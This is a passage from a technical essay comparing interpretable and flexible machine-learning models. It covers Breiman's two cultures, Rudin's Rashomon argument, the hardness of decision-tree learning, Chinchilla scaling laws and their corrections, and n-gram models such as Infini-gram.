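noise variance × parameters ÷ examples

where the noise variance is the average squared size of the part of the outcome that the features do not determine. Each extra parameter gives the model another way to fit the noise, and extra examples average the noise out. With noise variance *v* and *n* examples, the two models are equally good when 0.08 + 10*v*/*n* = 1,000*v*/*n*, which gives *n* = 990*v*/0.08 = 12,375*v*. They therefore cross at about 12,400 examples if the noise variance is 1, and at about 124,000 if it is 10.

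| Examples | Limited, noise 1 | Flexible, noise 1 | Limited, noise 10 | Flexible, noise 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 2.000 |
| 20,000 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.085 | 0.500 |
| 100,000 | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.080 | 0.001 | 0.080 | 0.010 |

With more data, the flexible model's avoidable error shrinks towards zero, while the limited model's stays at 0.08. Noise increases the amount of data the flexible model needs to overtake the limited one, but does not prevent it from doing so. Noise also makes the flexible model's eventual lead harder to notice. With unlimited data and a noise variance of 1, the total error is 1.08 for the limited model and 1.00 for the flexible one, a gap of 8%. With a noise variance of 10, the errors are 10.08 and 10.00, a gap of 0.8%, which could easily go unnoticed on an ordinary benchmark.

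The simple formula is exact only under idealised conditions. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives the version for new cases whose features follow a bell curve, which divides by the number of examples minus the number of parameters minus one. This moves the crossings to about 13,400 and 124,800. The part of the pattern that the limited model misses also acts like a little extra noise, but with 10 parameters the effect is negligible.

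A larger problem is that Mourtada's formula gives no finite answer unless the examples clearly outnumber the parameters. AlexNet had about 50 times as many parameters as training images, and it still did well on new photographs. Dziugaite and colleagues note that a class of models can have a huge capacity in general but a small one on the data it is used on, and that training may produce a model far better than the worst case. Counting parameters can therefore greatly overstate a neural network's estimation error, so the example probably makes flexible models look worse than they are.

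Flexible models can also benefit when noise is low. The usual bound on the gap between training and test error is proportional to √(capacity/examples). If a class contains a model with almost no error, a tighter bound can apply, proportional to capacity/examples. With 100,000 examples and ignoring constants, the usual bound for a readable class with capacity 10 is √(10/100,000) = 0.01. If only a flexible class with capacity 1,000 contains a nearly perfect model, its bound is 1,000/100,000, which is also 0.01. The readable class then gains no advantage from having a hundredth of the capacity.

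### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assume that outcomes follow a formula of a certain form, usually a weighted sum plus random noise. They estimate the weights and draw conclusions from them. Algorithmic modellers treat the mechanism that produces the outcomes as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on held-out data. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians were data modellers.

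His main complaint was that data modellers' conclusions describe the model, and are wrong about nature if the model imitates nature badly. The usual checks seldom reveal this mismatch, which is the approximation error described above. When he simulated data with seven variables and a controlled amount of curvature, standard tests accepted a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme.

Breiman had reached these views during thirteen years as a consultant. In one project, his team tried to forecast ozone in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, using linear regression with added squares and products. The forecasts failed because they gave too many false alarms. In another project, he used a compound's mass spectrum, a chart of the weights of its fragments, to predict whether the compound contained chlorine. A decision tree choosing among 1,500 yes-or-no questions was right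 95% of the time. The questions came from research into how chlorine appears in mass spectra, so this success for algorithmic modelling relied on a lot of hand-built structure.

He then wrote, "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. His evidence was a comparison between single decision trees and random forests, which he invented. A random forest combines perhaps 100 trees, each built with some randomness in the choice of questions, and predicts by majority vote. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten of his data sets, including these five.

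| Data set | Single tree, % wrong | Forest, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He recommended aiming for accuracy first, then trying to understand the model.

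The same paper named the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same events. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a regression, and typically many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each equation implies that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He argued that data modellers could not claim to have found nature's mechanism if a different one fitted equally well.

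Breiman's two cultures do not match the division between black-box and white-box models, because decision trees belong to his algorithmic culture but are readable. *Breiman's two cultures* (2021), a commentary on his paper, adds a third group, models built from scientific theory, and argues that modern tools allow mixtures of all three.

### Rudin's reply

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts the Rashomon effect and uses it against the Occam dilemma. She argues that if many different models are about equally good, some of them are likely to be simple. Her argument starts from noise and relies on proofs and experiments from *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which she co-wrote.

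Noise makes a model's measured error less reliable. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and chance then flips 20% of the true answers, its error rate rises to 26%. On a sample of 1,000 cases, its measured error then typically differs from its true error rate by about 1.4 percentage points, up from 0.9 before the flips. Semenova and colleagues proved that random flips always increase this variation.

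When scores vary more, a good training score is weaker evidence of a good test score. An analyst who checks models on held-out data will notice the gap between the two scores and switch to a simpler class of models. The researchers simulated such an analyst choosing the depth of a decision tree on four data sets. As they added noise, the best depth fell.

In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best. Allowing decision trees one more level adds many new trees to the class, and far more of them are bad than good. Semenova and colleagues proved this for trees under certain assumptions about the features and the leaves, and found the same pattern with trees or linear models on 19 data sets. If a large share of a class is nearly optimal, the good models may include some from an even simpler class. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) summarises the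 result by saying that one large set of good models can span a wide range of complexity.

Semenova and colleagues also tested whether noise directly increases the number of near-best models, without any action by an analyst. They flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets and counted the decision trees of depth four that performed nearly as well as the best one. On average, the number of such trees rose with the noise.

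Rudin concludes that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. She calls computer vision and language "non-noisy", because an image that contains a chair always contains a chair. Neural networks dominate those fields, but she writes that they have had no noticeable effect on many noisy problems "because they can't".

Breiman's own results partly support her. The forest made only 4% fewer errors than the tree on diabetes, a medical outcome that is hard to predict, but 64% fewer on handwritten digits, which people read almost perfectly. The breast cancer result fits her view less well, because the forest halved the errors there.

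She also argues that Breiman compared forests with the wrong simple models. A linear model must change the predicted risk by the same amount for each year of age, but the actual risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. A GAM can fit that curve and remain readable. Breiman's trees came from CART, a program he had helped to write in 1984, which adds one question at a time without checking whether a different combination would work better. He treated its performance as that of decision trees in general.

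Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac and was one of Breiman's original commentators, had already disagreed with him. Hoadley reported that all his scorecards with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data. One of them slightly beat a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. She had a similar experience when her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from records dating back to the 1880s. Boosting (the method behind boosted trees) and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression, a linear method. The readable model let the power company's engineers spot problems in the data, and accuracy improved as a result.

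### What the theorems require

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) provides the last step in Rudin's argument, from many good models to simple good models. Its existence theorem has three main conditions. First, a small change in a model's predictions must cause only a small change in its loss. Second, every good complex model must have a simple model that makes similar predictions. Third, the set of good complex models must be large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of models, not just isolated ones. If all three hold, each separate neighbourhood contains at least one simple model with nearly the same training loss.

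The theorem depends mainly on the condition about closeness. Mathematicians have proved that this condition holds for some pairs of classes. For instance, a step function with enough steps can come as close as desired to any bounded curve. But this may take thousands of steps, and a tree with thousands of endings is not readable. For recognising photographs, nobody has found a tree that fits on a page and makes nearly the same predictions as a good network. If no such tree exists, the theorem does not apply, however many good networks there are.

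In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in random details, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. One of their tasks was CIFAR-10, which involves sorting small photographs into ten categories and has about as little noise as Rudin's chair example. Many of the networks were almost equally accurate, although they sometimes disagreed about individual pictures. The Rashomon effect therefore does not require noise. Because all the networks for this task had the same design, finding many good ones is little evidence about whether a simple model could match them.

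Another theorem in the 2019 paper says that if the simple class contains a model whose true error is close to the best complex model's, training within the simple class will give nearly the best accuracy on new data. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that nobody can check this condition, because it depends on errors over all possible cases. They illustrate it with a simple class drawn at random from 100,000 complex models. If 1% of the complex models are good, a random sample of 526 will almost certainly include a good one. They also say that real readable models are not a random sample.

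The proofs about noise are incomplete too. Semenova and colleagues state that the evidence linking noise to the number of good models is mostly experimental. Their main theorems use a loss that counts wrong answers, so it jumps from 0 to 1, while the existence theorem needs a loss that changes smoothly. The results therefore do not combine into a single proof.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests a practical test that avoids these difficulties, which is to run several standard methods, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, a large set of good models probably exists and it is worth searching for a readable one. This is sensible advice, though in such cases logistic regression, which is often fairly readable, has already matched the black boxes.

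### Next-word prediction as a test

Rudin defines a noisy problem as one in which the outcome is random given the inputs. Next-word prediction is noisy by that definition, because dozens of words could follow "She opened the door and saw a". If four words were equally likely and no others were possible, even a perfect model would have an average loss of 1.39 nats. Scaling laws for language models usually include a constant for this unavoidable loss. Large neural networks dominate next-word prediction despite this noise.

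Noise gives an analyst good reason to simplify a model trained on a few thousand patients, but much less reason to simplify one trained on trillions of words, partly because of the difference in the amount of data. The bound that Semenova and colleagues use to link noise to poor test performance shrinks as examples accumulate, and its main term halves when the number of examples quadruples.

The other reason is that the predictable part of language is complicated. The next word may depend on grammar, on facts about the world, or on something a character did fifty pages earlier. A small readable model misses most of this, so its approximation error is large. In the worked example, the crossing point is the noise variance times the number of extra parameters, divided by the limited model's approximation error. Raising the noise variance from 1 to 10 and the approximation error from 0.08 to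 0.8 therefore leaves the crossing point at 12,375 examples. So a flexible model can overtake a limited one as early on a noisy problem with a complicated pattern as on a less noisy problem with a simpler pattern.

Rudin could answer that people mostly want language models for tasks with nearly definite answers, such as arithmetic or writing working computer programs. That is true of some uses, but the networks acquire much of their ability by training to predict the next word, a task with considerable noise.

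Noise also depends on the model's inputs. Breiman described it as the effect of unmeasured variables. The next word of a novel is less random to a model given the previous chapters than to one given only the last sentence. Extra inputs can thus make some of the noise predictable, but they also make the model more complicated. For other problems, the missing information does not exist yet. Semenova and colleagues mention a prisoner whose chance of reoffending depends on whether he later finds a job.

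Rudin's division into noisy and non-noisy problems is therefore too simple, although her advice for typical tabular data may still be right. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) agrees that near-equal models are common in noisy tasks such as predicting reoffending. Such tasks often combine heavy noise with limited data and a fairly simple pattern, all of which favour a readable model. Rudin's statement that neural networks "can't" do better on noisy problems goes beyond the theorems, which do not rule out an advantage for flexible models given enough data.

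### Why good small models are hard to find

Even if an accurate readable model exists, a computer may be unable to find it. Suppose a patient reacts badly to treatment if he takes exactly one of two drugs, and that half of all patients take each drug, independently of the other. A decision tree that splits on both drugs has four leaves and is always right. But knowing about only one of the drugs doesn't help predict the risk, so CART, which chooses the single most informative split at each step, has no basis for choosing either. If it missed the accurate tree, the failure would be pure optimisation error.

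Checking every tree avoids such mistakes, but the number of trees grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that a version of the problem of finding the best tree is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of well-known problems that no one knows how to solve quickly in general.

*Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) shows that finding an accurate decision tree within any fixed multiple of a given size, such as 100 times, is NP-hard even when some tree of that size describes the data perfectly. The problem remains NP-hard if the algorithm can request the correct answer for any input. Someone converting a trained black box into a small tree has this access, so the result also limits attempts to replace black boxes with readable copies.

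Their proof starts from another hard puzzle, which is to find the smallest set of towns on a map such that every road has at least one end in the set. Koch and colleagues turn any map into a yes-or-no function whose smallest tree grows with the size of that set. A program that could reliably find a tree very close to the smallest would therefore solve the puzzle. They then combine several copies of the function into one that returns "yes" when an odd number of the copies do, which multiplies the gap. If it is hard to get within 1% of the smallest tree for one copy, it is hard to get within a factor of two for 70 copies, since 1.01⁷⁰ is about 2.

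The result assumes that NP ≠ RP, which roughly means that no fast method can solve these puzzles, even by making random choices. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.

Such theorems concern the worst case as problems grow. The running time of the simplest exact method for trees roughly doubles with each extra yes-or-no feature. Real data are usually easier than the worst case. Rudin reports that modern programs find accurate sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even for large data sets, and the sleep score took an hour. The hardness results explain why readable models need specialised search programs, but they do not rule out a readable model for a hospital with 33 features.

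#### Exchanging readability for easier search

Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from a textbook in which giving up readability makes an infeasible search easy without changing what the model can express. The readable model is a rule made of three alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "over 60 and high blood pressure, or BMI over 40, or male and a heavy snorer". Under the same assumption, NP ≠ RP, no fast program can reliably find an accurate rule of this form.

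Any such rule can be rewritten as a long list of statements that must all be true, each requiring at least one of three conditions. If the three alternatives contain five conditions each, the list has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 statements. A program can learn this form easily. It starts with every possible statement and crosses out each one that is false for some patient known to have the disease. With 33 yes-or-no features, it starts with 66³ = 287,496 statements, which a computer can check in moments.

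The long list can express every rule that the short form can, so in principle neither form has an advantage in accuracy. But the number of examples needed to guarantee a good result grows in proportion to the number of features for the short form, and to the cube of that number for the long one. The method also needs noise-free examples, because one wrongly diagnosed patient could make it cross out true statements. In this case, at least, the opaque form needs more data but avoids an impossible amount of computation.

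### Why large networks are easier to train

A neural network's loss changes smoothly with its weights, so the training algorithm can calculate how to adjust all of them at once, using a few times the computation of one prediction. The limits that make a model readable usually rule this out. In a point-based score, for example, a feature is either included or not, and its points are whole numbers, so neither can be adjusted in small steps.

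Bottou and Bousquet showed that the search need not minimise the training loss exactly, because that loss is only an estimate of the loss on new data. Ordinary gradient descent uses every training example in each step. Stochastic gradient descent uses one randomly chosen example, so each step takes little computation but is erratic. It is slow to minimise the training loss exactly, because halving the remaining error takes about twice as many steps. But the number of steps does not depend on the size of the training set, so stochastic gradient descent reaches a given test error soonest when computing time is short and examples are plentiful.

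Their proof covers models whose loss has a single valley, so that every downhill path leads to the same lowest point. Neural networks have many valleys, and in the worst case they too are hard to train. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that even deciding whether a three-unit network can fit a given set of examples perfectly is NP-complete. The contrast between trees and networks therefore comes from experience with large networks on real data, not from a theorem that networks are easy to train and trees are hard.

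Larger networks seem to be easier to train. Simon Du and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent will almost certainly fit the training examples perfectly if a network with one hidden layer is wide enough. Their proof requires a width that grows with the sixth power of the number of examples, which for 1,000 examples means around 10¹⁸ units. Later proofs require far fewer units, but they still do not fully describe the networks people use, and they cover only the training loss.

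A common conjecture is that a very large network has so many good settings of its weights that gradient descent finds one from almost any starting point. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest something similar about large sets of good models in general. Breiman's 32 solutions and Apicella's pools of networks are consistent with this idea but do not prove it.

### What only measurement can settle

The worked example assumed an approximation error of 0.08. For a real problem, the theory does not give this number, because it depends on the unknown pattern in the data. Measuring it would require finding the best readable model, which may be too hard, and knowing the noise level, which is also unknown. If a forest is wrong about 24% of diabetes cases, all of that error could be noise, or a better model could remove a third of it. Patients with identical records and different outcomes would reveal some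 of the noise, but few records are identical when there are dozens of features.

Experiments can separate the sources of error to some extent. If a longer search improves a readable model, part of its error was optimisation error. If more data improves it, part was estimation error. If neither helps while a black box trained on the same data keeps improving, the readable model's form is probably limiting its accuracy. If the two models are equally accurate, the result is harder to interpret, because the black box may need more examples than anyone has collected.

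Theory does not predict how quickly a large network's loss on real text or images will fall as parameters and data increase, so researchers have to train models of different sizes and fit a curve to the results.

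## Training runs at increasing scale

Researchers measure how quickly loss falls with scale by training a family of models that share a design but differ in size and amount of training data. They fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the models' final losses and use it to predict the loss of a model they can afford to train only once.

### The Chinchilla experiment

In the most influential experiment of this kind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 transformers to find out how to split a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. The models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

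One group of runs compared models of various sizes at each of nine compute budgets, with larger models getting fewer tokens so that total compute stayed the same. At every budget, an intermediate size had the lowest loss, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest had seen too little text.

They also fitted one formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from the fit. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, so it estimates the noise in language. A/N^a is the approximation error of a model with N parameters. B/D^b covers both estimation error and optimisation error, because limited text limits both the sample and the number of training steps. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents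 a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

The published fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For a model with 10 billion parameters, N^a is 10^3.4, or about 2,512, so the size term A/N^a is 406.4/2,512, or about 0.16.

| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size term | 0.35 | 0.16 |
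| Data term | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Predicted loss | 2.58 | 2.13 |

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the larger run needs 100 times as much compute, 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs instead of 1.2 × 10²⁰. The larger run halves the avoidable part of the loss, from 0.89 to 0.44 nats, and raises the model's typical probability for the correct next token from about 1 in 13 to 1 in 8. The predicted loss would be 2.30 if the designers spent all the extra compute on model size and kept the same 20 billion tokens, or 2.19 if they spent it all on text.

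In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published an earlier scaling law which recommended that, with ten times the compute, a model should be 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters and usually shrinks over a run. Kaplan's team planned every run for the same number of tokens and used losses from partway through, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. Many of the Kaplan team's models also had under 100 million parameters, too few to reveal a slight bend in the curve at larger scales.

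The DeepMind team then tested their prediction using the same amount of compute as Gopher, the company's largest language model. This budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine in the experiment. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, but the new curves implied that a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters would use that compute better. The team trained one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and named it Chinchilla. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It also had a lower loss on every part of a large text collection, though Hoffmann and colleagues gave this less weight because Chinchilla's larger training set could have included some of the test text.

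### Corrections and current use

The 2022 numbers contained mistakes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 results from the coloured dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. DeepMind had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. It would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify the small uncertainty it reported.

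The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. They give 2.53 and 2.13 nats for the two models in the table, so little changes at that scale. But for a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the published fit predicts 1.80 nats, which is below the corrected fit's minimum possible loss of 1.82. The correction also removes a contradiction between the team's methods. At Chinchilla's scale, the original formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio the team used.

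Chinchilla's practical advice has held up better than its numerical estimates. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds the advice robust and shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to compute raised to the power (a − b)/(a + b). Since a and b are nearly equal, this power is close to zero, and the ratio hardly changes as compute grows.

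The 2022 fit is now of historical interest because it describes one team's text, tokens and training methods, and it is not a sound basis for predicting the loss of a 2026 model. The 20-to-1 ratio also ignores the cost of running a model after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train small models on far more text than the ratio recommends, because small models are cheap to run. The method is still in use. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, scaling laws influence the design of frontier models and how companies allocate compute.

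Mlodozeniec and Frei also found that these predictions can be very uncertain. The formula has only five constants, but different values of them can fit the data equally well, which is an example of Breiman's Rashomon effect. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other values that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss. A more thorough search for the best fit narrows this range, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

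It is well established that larger models trained on more text reach a lower loss, but how much compute a given improvement will take is much less certain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fits the original runs well but predicts poorly for runs that use at least 50 times as much compute. A revised formula in *Skaling* (2026) made smaller errors in most such tests. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices about training and fitting can change the conclusions, and that many papers omit the details needed to check them.

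### Simple learners and a billion words

Researchers ran similar experiments on much simpler models two decades earlier. Banko and Brill (2001) wanted a better grammar checker. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, they trained models to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text contains the correct choices, so they could collect a billion words of training examples, about 1,000 times more than anyone had used for the task.

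The experiment compared four learners. The most readable kept a table of how often each word had appeared between a given pair of neighbours, and it filled a gap with the word that had the highest count for that pair. If it had never seen the pair, it tried the word before the gap alone, then the word after it, and finally chose whichever word was more common overall. The other three learners combined evidence from a wider window of words and from parts of speech.

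All four improved by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in text, and none had levelled off at a billion words. For example, as the text grew from a million words to a billion, accuracy rose from 81.8% to 90.2% for "among" and "between", and from 96.2% to 98.8% for "then" and "than".

The companion paper, Banko and Brill's *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reports that the counting learner trained on 10 million words beat every other learner trained on one million, so at that scale more text improved results more than a better method did. The counting learner was among the best at a million words but the worst at a billion. It used only two neighbouring words, so its approximation error was large, and more text could not reduce that error.

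Banko and Brill then examined the errors that Winnow, one of the stronger learners, still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that was absent from the training text, which more text could fix. In 42%, more text would not help because the features did not contain enough information to decide, as when choosing between "you're" and "your" in "It's like you're king of the hill".

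### Models that count word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token by counting such sequences. If a text contains "a cup of" 1,000 times and "a cup of tea" 300 times, the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.3 after "a cup of". Anyone can check this prediction by counting the passages in the text.

Google built a very large model of this kind for machine translation. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, more than Chinchilla used 15 years later, and stored up to 300 billion n-grams. Brants and Xu (2009), in *Distributed Language Models*, reported that translation quality rose by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of the text, even at 2 trillion tokens. Longer sequences helped less. Joshua Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*,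 tried sequences of up to 20 words and found that performance levelled off at five to seven.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed the limit on sequence length and extended the counting to 5 trillion tokens. A table of every sequence would have been impossibly large, so they sorted all the positions in the text alphabetically by the text that follows each one. This puts every occurrence of a phrase in one block of the list, and a program can count them in under 20 milliseconds by finding the block's two ends. To predict a token, Infini-gram finds the longest stretch of text immediately before it that also occurs in the collection, then counts which tokens followed that stretch there.

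Liu and colleagues measured accuracy with a 360-billion-token collection, after removing documents that overlapped with the test text. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half. A traditional 5-gram model predicted 29% of tokens correctly, and Infini-gram predicted 47%. When at least 15 preceding tokens matched the collection, Infini-gram was correct more than 75% of the time. An interpretable model can therefore benefit from trillions of tokens, at least where new text repeats passages from the collection.

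#### Why counting stalls

Suppose the text so far is "The vet cleaned the wound and bandaged the otter's left", and the next word is "paw". No document contains exactly these words, so their count is zero, and the model can't divide by it to estimate the probability of the next word. The model instead drops words from the start of the phrase, one at a time, until it finds a match. The remaining phrase might be only "otter's left", or just "left". By then the model has discarded "vet" and "bandaged", the words that make "paw" likely, so it may predict "side" or "the" instead.

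Even when Infini-gram finds a match, it can rule out the correct next word. If "otter's left" occurs twice in the collection, followed by "ear" and "eye", the model gives "paw" a probability of zero. If "paw" is the actual next word in the test text, the average loss becomes infinite. Older n-gram models avoided this by reserving a little probability for unseen words. Liu and colleagues did not do this, so they never calculated a loss for Infini-gram alone.

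A model that relies on counts of exact word sequences can't draw on similar sentences. A thousand reports of vets bandaging dogs' paws add nothing to its count for vets bandaging otters' paws. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, and training tends to give related words similar lists, so a sentence about dogs also changes what the network predicts about otters.

More text allows longer matches, but their length grows slowly. If ten words could plausibly come next at each point, each additional word of context multiplies the number of possible phrases by ten. Matching one more word equally reliably therefore takes ten times as much text, and matching three more takes 1,000 times as much. In Infini-gram's test, which searched 360 billion tokens, the longest match for half of the tokens was six preceding tokens or fewer.

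### Why loss follows a power law

Under a power law, multiplying model size or training data by ten reduces the corresponding loss term by the same factor, whatever the starting point. In the published Chinchilla fit, halving the size term takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text. Researchers have proposed several theories to explain this pattern.

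Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, offer a geometric theory of how loss falls as networks grow. They suppose that the data vary in only *d* independent ways, even if each example contains thousands of numbers. A network with N parameters in effect divides this *d*-dimensional space into about N regions and fits a flat approximation in each. The width of a region is proportional to 1/N^(1/*d*). The error of a flat approximation to a smooth surface shrinks with the square of the width, and the squared error with its fourth power, so the loss is proportional to 1/N^(4/*d*). Doubling the parameters therefore halves the loss when *d* is 4, but halving it takes about 1,000 times as many parameters when *d* is 40. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the pattern on artificial data whose dimension they controlled, and tested it on image classifiers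 and language models.

The geometric theory covers only some cases. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) distinguishes those cases from a simpler one, in which the model's size stays fixed while the amount of data, D, increases. The loss then approaches the lowest value a model of that size can reach, and the remaining gap is proportional to 1/D.

Another theory, proposed by Michaud and colleagues in 2023, is that a network learns many separate pieces of knowledge, starting with those needed most often. If the importance of the *k*-th most common piece is proportional to 1/*k*^1.34, then once a network has learned the first N pieces, the importance of all the rest adds up to roughly a constant divided by N^0.34. Chinchilla's size term has the same exponent. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws from a similar pattern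 in language, where the *k*-th most common word occurs roughly 1/*k* times as often as the most common one. The derivation takes several steps, each with its own assumptions.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that training on more text lets a network use words further back. The connection between two words weakens with the distance *n* between them, in proportion to 1/*n*^β. A network can learn the connection only if it is stronger than the chance variation in the text, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√P for P tokens. Setting the two equal gives a usable context length that grows as P^(1/(2β)). As the context length *n* grows, the next word becomes easier to predict, and the avoidable loss falls as 1/*n*^γ. The avoidable loss therefore falls with the amount of text as 1/P^(γ/(2β)).

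Both β and γ are properties of the text, so Cagnetta and colleagues could predict the exponent without fitting it to the scaling curve. They measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325 for a collection of simple children's stories, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. The prediction for Wikipedia articles was 0.141. Both predictions matched the measured loss curves of small transformers quite well. However, they needed the losses of trained networks to estimate γ, so the test was not fully independent.

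On the children's stories, ten times as much text would multiply a network's usable context by about 3.7 and cut its avoidable loss by 35%. For an exact-match model whose context grows from six words to seven, the same formula gives a cut of about 5%. This comparison is rough because it assumes ten plausible next words. Cagnetta and colleagues expect n-gram models and shallow networks to scale worse than their theory predicts, because these models cannot quickly learn to use a long context even when the data contain enough evidence.

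None of these theories is settled. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) listed at least three distinct explanations and called the causes poorly understood. Cagnetta and colleagues have since made the most specific predictions, but their experiments reached only a few tens of tokens of context. Current models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of over 100,000. They also cite Barkeshli and colleagues (2026), who found power laws in networks trained on artificial data with no power law built in. If that result holds generally, word frequencies cannot be the whole explanation.

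### What the curves justified

Before scaling laws, companies had little basis for predicting what a training run 100 times larger would achieve. Scaling laws let them use a curve from smaller runs to estimate roughly how much the loss would improve before paying for the larger run. Hoffmann and colleagues say that Kaplan's work led developers to train larger and larger models. Their own work on Chinchilla used scaling curves to show that companies were making a mistake in how they allocated their compute.

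Loss only loosely predicts what a model can do. In 2021 professional forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022. The scaling curves had correctly predicted that a smaller model trained on more text would have a lower loss, but they did not predict its MMLU score. Chinchilla also did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, despite its lower loss.

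Liu and colleagues averaged Infini-gram's probabilities with those of Llama 2, a neural language model with 70 billion parameters. This reduced the loss on held-out text from 1.54 to 1.37 nats, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with Infini-gram beat the 70-billion-parameter version without it. But in early tests the combination did not seem to help with writing new text, and sometimes made it worse, because Infini-gram occasionally predicted an irrelevant word that led the text off topic.

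Good scaling curves for opaque models do not prove that interpretable models could not have them. Google's n-gram models and Banko and Brill's learners also improved steadily with more data, though on measures other than language-model loss. Counting stalls because it requires exact matches, not because people can check the counts. An interpretable model that could apply what it learned about dogs to otters would avoid this problem. Researchers would have to train such a model at several sizes to find out how it scales, as they have since begun to do with language models that predict through named concepts.

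## How much progress came from compute

Scaling laws assume a fixed design, but designs and computers improved over the same years, so the gains from each are mixed together. Several studies have tried to separate them.

### Five fields, from chess to oil drilling

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered records of performance and computing power in five fields. For each field they fitted a straight line:

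performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The slope b is the improvement that accompanies a tenfold increase in computing power. The fit also gives R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. R² is 100% if every case falls exactly on the line and 0% if computing power does not help predict performance.

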